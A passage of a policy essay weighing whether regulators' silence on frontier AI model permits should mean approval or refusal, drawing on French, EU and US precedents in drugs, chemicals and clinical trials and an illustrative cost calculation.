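This weakens the case for silent approval, because a completed test that finds nothing is limited evidence of safety, and an unfinished test is weaker evidence still. But it also makes a signed approval less valuable. If examiners often miss dangerous capabilities, making a developer wait for their signature protects the public less than it would if the tests were as reliable as laboratory tests of drinking water.

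An authority may also finish its tests on time and still not know whether the model is dangerous. A permit law needs a rule for that case as well as for applications the authority has not examined.

### People who have not applied

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude models to attack about thirty organisations, and had broken into a few. An organisation could be attacked without being an Anthropic customer, and the targets had no say in the models' release.

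Advance notices like those for neighbours in France would not help much with a frontier model, because nobody can know whose network an attacker will choose. So the people at risk would depend almost entirely on the authority to protect them.

National security is the easiest of the four reasons to claim. Portelli and Sueur list the approval of gunsmiths and entry to highly sensitive defence zones among France's higher-law exceptions, and the White House cited similar concerns when it asked for early access to models with advanced cyber abilities. But a connection with security is evidently not enough for an exception, because France still lets silence count as approval for transfers of cryptographic tools, perhaps the closest thing on its lists to a frontier model.

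Security also makes a refusal harder to challenge. An authority may not want to show the developer, or even a judge, how it got a model to help with an attack. If silence counted as refusal and the reasons were secret, the developer would have little to argue against.

### Clinical trials, drugs and chemicals

Lawmakers have faced the same choice for other products whose dangers only testing can reveal.

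#### Clinical trials in the EU

The European Union's *Directive 2001/20/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) combined silent approval with written approval. The sponsor of an ordinary medicine trial, meaning the company or institution responsible for it, applied to the national authority, which had at most 60 days to object. If the authority did not object, the trial could begin, but only if an ethics committee, an independent body of health professionals and lay members, had given a favourable opinion.

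Trials of gene therapy, cell therapy and medicines containing genetically modified organisms needed written authorisation. The authority could take 30 extra days for these, and another 90 if it consulted a committee, bringing the maximum to 180 days. It had no time limit for therapies using cells from another species.

Under recital 11 of the directive, authorisation should be implicit as a rule and explicit in exceptional cases "raising especially complex problems". This reason for requiring explicit authorisation concerns how hard the product is to examine as well as how dangerous it might be, and it applies to frontier models at least as well as the argument from danger does. *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) later repealed the directive, so this is a historical example.

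#### American drugs before and after 1962

Under a 1938 US law, an application to sell a new drug took effect on the sixtieth day after filing unless the government intervened. The government could postpone that date to the 180th day at most, or refuse the application after offering a hearing.

Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), recalled that at least one drug went on sale because the sixtieth day had passed, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Woman Who Stood Between America and Epidemic Birth Defects*. One of her first assignments was the sedative thalidomide, which Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved, as Clarke recounts in *50 Years Ago*. Kelsey found the clinical trials badly inadequate and rejected the application. Thalidomide caused birth defects in thousands of babies abroad.

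Kelsey acted in time to keep thalidomide from being approved by silence, but it was only the second application she had handled, and she did not yet have a backlog. In its 1995 decision on security cameras, France's Constitutional Council refused to let protection depend on how busy an official was.

The U.S. *Drug Amendments of 1962* barred the sale of any new drug without an approval in effect. In *Bentex Pharmaceuticals Inc v. Richardson*, a U.S. appeals court described the change as replacing automatic approvals with "a positive act of approval". The government still had to approve the drug or offer a hearing within 180 days, unless the applicant agreed to a longer period. If the applicant accepted the hearing, it normally had to begin within 120 days of the offer, and the applicant could challenge a refusal in a federal appeals court.

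Congress did not specify what would happen if the 180 days passed without a decision, but a drug could not be sold until it was approved. The same law let the government suspend an approval immediately if the drug posed an imminent hazard to public health. Congress evidently expected that examiners would sometimes approve a dangerous drug even with as much time as they needed.

#### American chemicals before and after 2016

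The U.S. Code's *Manufacturing and processing notices* (2011) contains the old rule for new chemicals. A company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before it began manufacturing, and could then start unless the agency had stopped it. The EPA could extend the period by up to 90 days for good cause.

The EPA could have much less time than that. If a company gave notice on 1 March, the period ended on 30 May. But if the EPA wanted to restrict the chemical because it knew too little about the substance, it had to propose an order by 15 April, 45 days before the period ended. If the company then objected, the order did not take effect, and unless the objections persuaded the EPA, it had to ask a court for an injunction.

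Congress reversed the rule in 2016. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, a company may manufacture a new chemical only after the EPA has made a determination:

- If the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, the company may begin at once, even if the 90 days have not ended.
- If the EPA has too little information to judge, it must prohibit or limit the chemical, and the company may begin only within those limits.
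- If the chemical presents an unreasonable risk, the EPA must restrict or ban it as far as necessary to protect against that risk.

If the EPA misses the deadline, it must refund the company's fee and still make the determination. It keeps the fee if the company withheld required information or otherwise caused the delay. The refund puts some pressure on the agency without letting an unexamined chemical onto the market.

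The rule on insufficient information would suit frontier models well. If testers could not rule out that a model would help someone make biological weapons, the authority could let the developer sell access to vetted customers but forbid it to publish the weights.

Congress twice abandoned a rule that let a product go on sale because an agency had not acted. That is evidence of what legislators came to prefer, but the texts do not show how much harm the new rules prevented or how many useful products they delayed.

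### The case for silent approval

The case for silent approval is stronger for AI models than for plutonium, because very few people would benefit from quicker access to plutonium. A model that can find flaws in software can help an attacker, but it can also help the software's owner repair them first. A model with dangerous knowledge of biology may be useful to people developing vaccines. Software owners and vaccine developers have to do without these models while an application is pending. They are third parties too, and they have no part in the procedure.

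Silence can also be deliberate, as it was in the nineteenth-century administration that Laferrière described. A government that disliked an AI company, or favoured its rival, could leave an application unanswered without ever giving a reason that a judge could examine. There are only a few leading developers, so several months of silence could affect which of them dominates the market.

An honest office may lack staff. Few people know how to test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and AI companies also want to hire them. If silence means refusal, a legislature can save money on testers while the delay harms developers and their customers. Under silent approval, a legislature that underfunds the office has to answer for the untested models that go on sale.

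Deadlines may also work best where the stakes are highest, because no official would want to be responsible for a dangerous silent approval. Dutch officials feared unlawful silent permits more than penalties, and an official who knows that an untested frontier model will go on sale on 1 June has a strong reason to finish reviewing it by 31 May. Silent approval of dangerous models might therefore be rare.

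Delay may also do little to improve safety. A developer waiting for a permit to release a model could still use it internally unless the law forbade that too, and a competitor in another country might publish something similar in the meantime.

### Putting numbers on the two errors

Whether silence should count as approval or refusal depends on how often an authority fails to answer, how many of the unanswered applications should be refused, and how much harm wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals each cause. The figures in this example are invented.

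Suppose an authority receives 1,000 applications and leaves 20 per cent of them unanswered at the deadline. One per cent of those 200 should be refused, so two are dangerous and 198 are harmless. A wrongful delay costs €1 million on average.

If silence means refusal, delays cost harmless applicants €198 million. Silent approval avoids that cost but puts two dangerous products on sale, so it is cheaper only if the harm from a wrongful approval averages less than €99 million.

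Now suppose that officials answer more applications because they fear approving something by accident, so that only 2 per cent, or 20, remain unanswered. On average, 0.2 of those 20 are dangerous, which is one dangerous unanswered application for every 5,000 received. The limit rises to €990 million.

| For 1,000 applications | Silent refusal | Silent approval, same delays | Silent approval, fewer delays |
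|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswered | 200 | 200 | 20 |
| Harmless but delayed | 198 | 0 | 0 |
| Dangerous but approved | 0 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Cost of delay | €198 million | None | None |
| Cheaper than silent refusal if average harm is below | Does not apply | €99 million | €990 million |

In general, silent approval is cheaper if

H < r × D × (1 − p) / p

where H is the average harm from a wrongful approval, D is the cost of a wrongful delay, and p is the share of unanswered applications that deserve refusal. The factor r is the number of unanswered applications under silent refusal divided by the number under silent approval. In the last column it is 200 divided by 20, or 10.

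The higher limit holds only if the extra answers are as good as the ones officials would have given with more time. Under pressure, officials answer 180 more applications, of which 1.8 are dangerous on average. If they approve half of those by mistake, there are 1.1 wrongful approvals instead of 0.2, and the limit falls to €180 million. If they approve all of them, the limit returns to €99 million, because the extra answers have stopped no dangerous applications. Hurried officials might also refuse harmless applications, and applicants would then lose some of the time that silent approval was supposed to save.

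The unanswered applications may also be more dangerous than the rest. Examiners probably take longest over difficult cases, and a developer with something to hide has a reason to file when the office is busiest. If 5 per cent of the unanswered applications should be refused, instead of 1 per cent, the limits fall to €19 million and €190 million.

Other changes strengthen the case for silent approval. If the tests are so unreliable that examiners eventually approve half of the dangerous models, silent refusal prevents only half as much harm, and both limits double. €1 million may also be far too low a figure for the cost of delaying a leading model. At €300 million, the limits would be €29.7 billion and €297 billion. However, competitors may gain much of what the developer loses, because customers who cannot buy the new model can buy another one. The cost to society, which is what matters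 here, could therefore be much smaller than the developer's loss.

The average harm is the hardest figure to estimate. Suppose that one in 20 wrongful approvals causes a disaster costing €50 billion and the rest do no damage. The average is then €2.5 billion, well above the €990 million limit. Yet an authority would have about a 60 per cent chance of seeing no harm from its first ten wrongful approvals, and might then conclude that silent approval was working.

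The calculation also weights every euro equally, although developers bear much of the loss from delay and strangers may bear the losses from a disaster. It assigns a monetary value to deaths but includes no method for choosing that value.

### Limiting delay in other ways

An authority's silence can keep a model off the market for a limited time rather than indefinitely. Suppose a developer files a complete application on 1 March and the authority has 60 days to decide, until 30 April. The law could allow one extension if the authority gives reasons, as the EU Services Directive does for service permits, but cap it at 30 days, until 30 May.

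If the authority is still silent then, the application counts as refused and the developer can go to court. The law could give the court 15 days to rule, until 14 June, and give the authority another 14 days to obey any order to decide. If everyone kept to the timetable, the developer would have its answer by 28 June, 119 days after it applied.

In this procedure, the judge would need to know only when the application was complete, whether the authority had extended the period properly and whether it had answered. None of this requires secret test results, so secrecy would become a problem only if the authority later refused the permit and the developer challenged its reasons. The judge would not have to decide whether the model was safe, and could hardly dictate the decision, as Latvian courts sometimes do, when nobody had finished testing the model.

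An authority could still argue that the application was incomplete. The law should list in advance the documents and the access to the model that testers need. It could also give testers a short period, for example ten days, to report anything missing. Otherwise an authority could ask for one more experiment on the last day and restart the review.

A court order also needs a consequence for an agency that ignores it. The usual Dutch court penalty of at most €15,000 would be trivial beside the cost of delaying a frontier model. If developers paid for the testing, having to refund their fees, as the EPA must, would affect the agency's budget more directly. But neither measure would put as much pressure on a legislature to fund testers as silent approval does, because silent approval could let an untested model go on sale. A law based on silent refusal would need to secure the testers' funding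 in some other way.

Silent approval would be easier to defend for small changes to a model that the authority had already examined. French ministries often distinguished between first permits and renewals in a similar way. Developers update their models frequently, and if every small change needed a full examination, testers would have less time for new models.

The list of small changes would have to be narrow. It might include a translated menu or a fix for badly formatted tables. It should exclude further training, new tools such as the ability to run code, weaker safeguards and publication of the weights. A change that looks minor can still make a model more dangerous, for example if it lets a model that could only describe an attack carry out the steps.

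Developers would have a reason to describe large changes as small ones. The Services Directive requires service businesses to report changes that mean they no longer meet the conditions for their permit. An AI law could add random checks and cancel any silent approval that rested on a false description. It would also need to limit the number of small changes, because twenty harmless-looking updates might together produce a model that nobody had examined.

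Another compromise, modelled on the old rule for clinical trials, would let a government's silence count as approval if an independent evaluator had examined the model and expressly approved it. This would ease the shortage of government testers, but it would work only if the evaluator were truly independent, and one that the developer chose and paid would be a poor substitute for an ethics committee.

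### Where the comparison fails

France's administrative exceptions also include boat registration and study arrangements for students with disabilities, according to Senators Portelli and Sueur. Neither seems to have been exempted because silent approval would endanger the public. The senators attributed the large number of exceptions mainly to the importance of the decisions, citing refugee status, which nobody thought should be granted by silence. But they did not count how many exceptions had such a reason and how many let slow offices avoid a deadline. France's exemption of two-thirds of its state procedures is therefore not a reason to exempt AI models.

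The number of applications also differs greatly. The Services Directive and the French law govern thousands of kinds of routine permit, whereas an authority for frontier models might receive 20 applications a year. If it left 20 per cent unanswered and one per cent of those deserved refusal, a dangerous model would be among them about once every 25 years. The authority could not learn from experience whether treating silence as approval or as refusal worked better, and the harm from one mistaken approval could outweigh decades of benefits.

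Officials are also unlikely to forget an application when there are so few. If they did not answer, it would probably be because they could not finish the tests or had chosen not to reply. A deadline that reminds officials of neglected files would therefore be less useful than it is in a prefecture, and a developer would have more need of a court that could deal with deliberate silence.

French ministries also knew what they were exempting. They didn't have to test a shipment of explosives to know it was dangerous. Regulators would examine a frontier model to find out whether it is dangerous, so lawmakers have to decide which models need examining before anyone knows the result. If they choose by computing power or spending, they will delay some models that turn out to be harmless.

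A national permit also controls less when the product is software. A climbing hall that cannot open in Lyon cannot serve those customers from another country, but a developer abroad can publish a model's weights for anyone to download, including people in a country whose authority has not yet answered the application.
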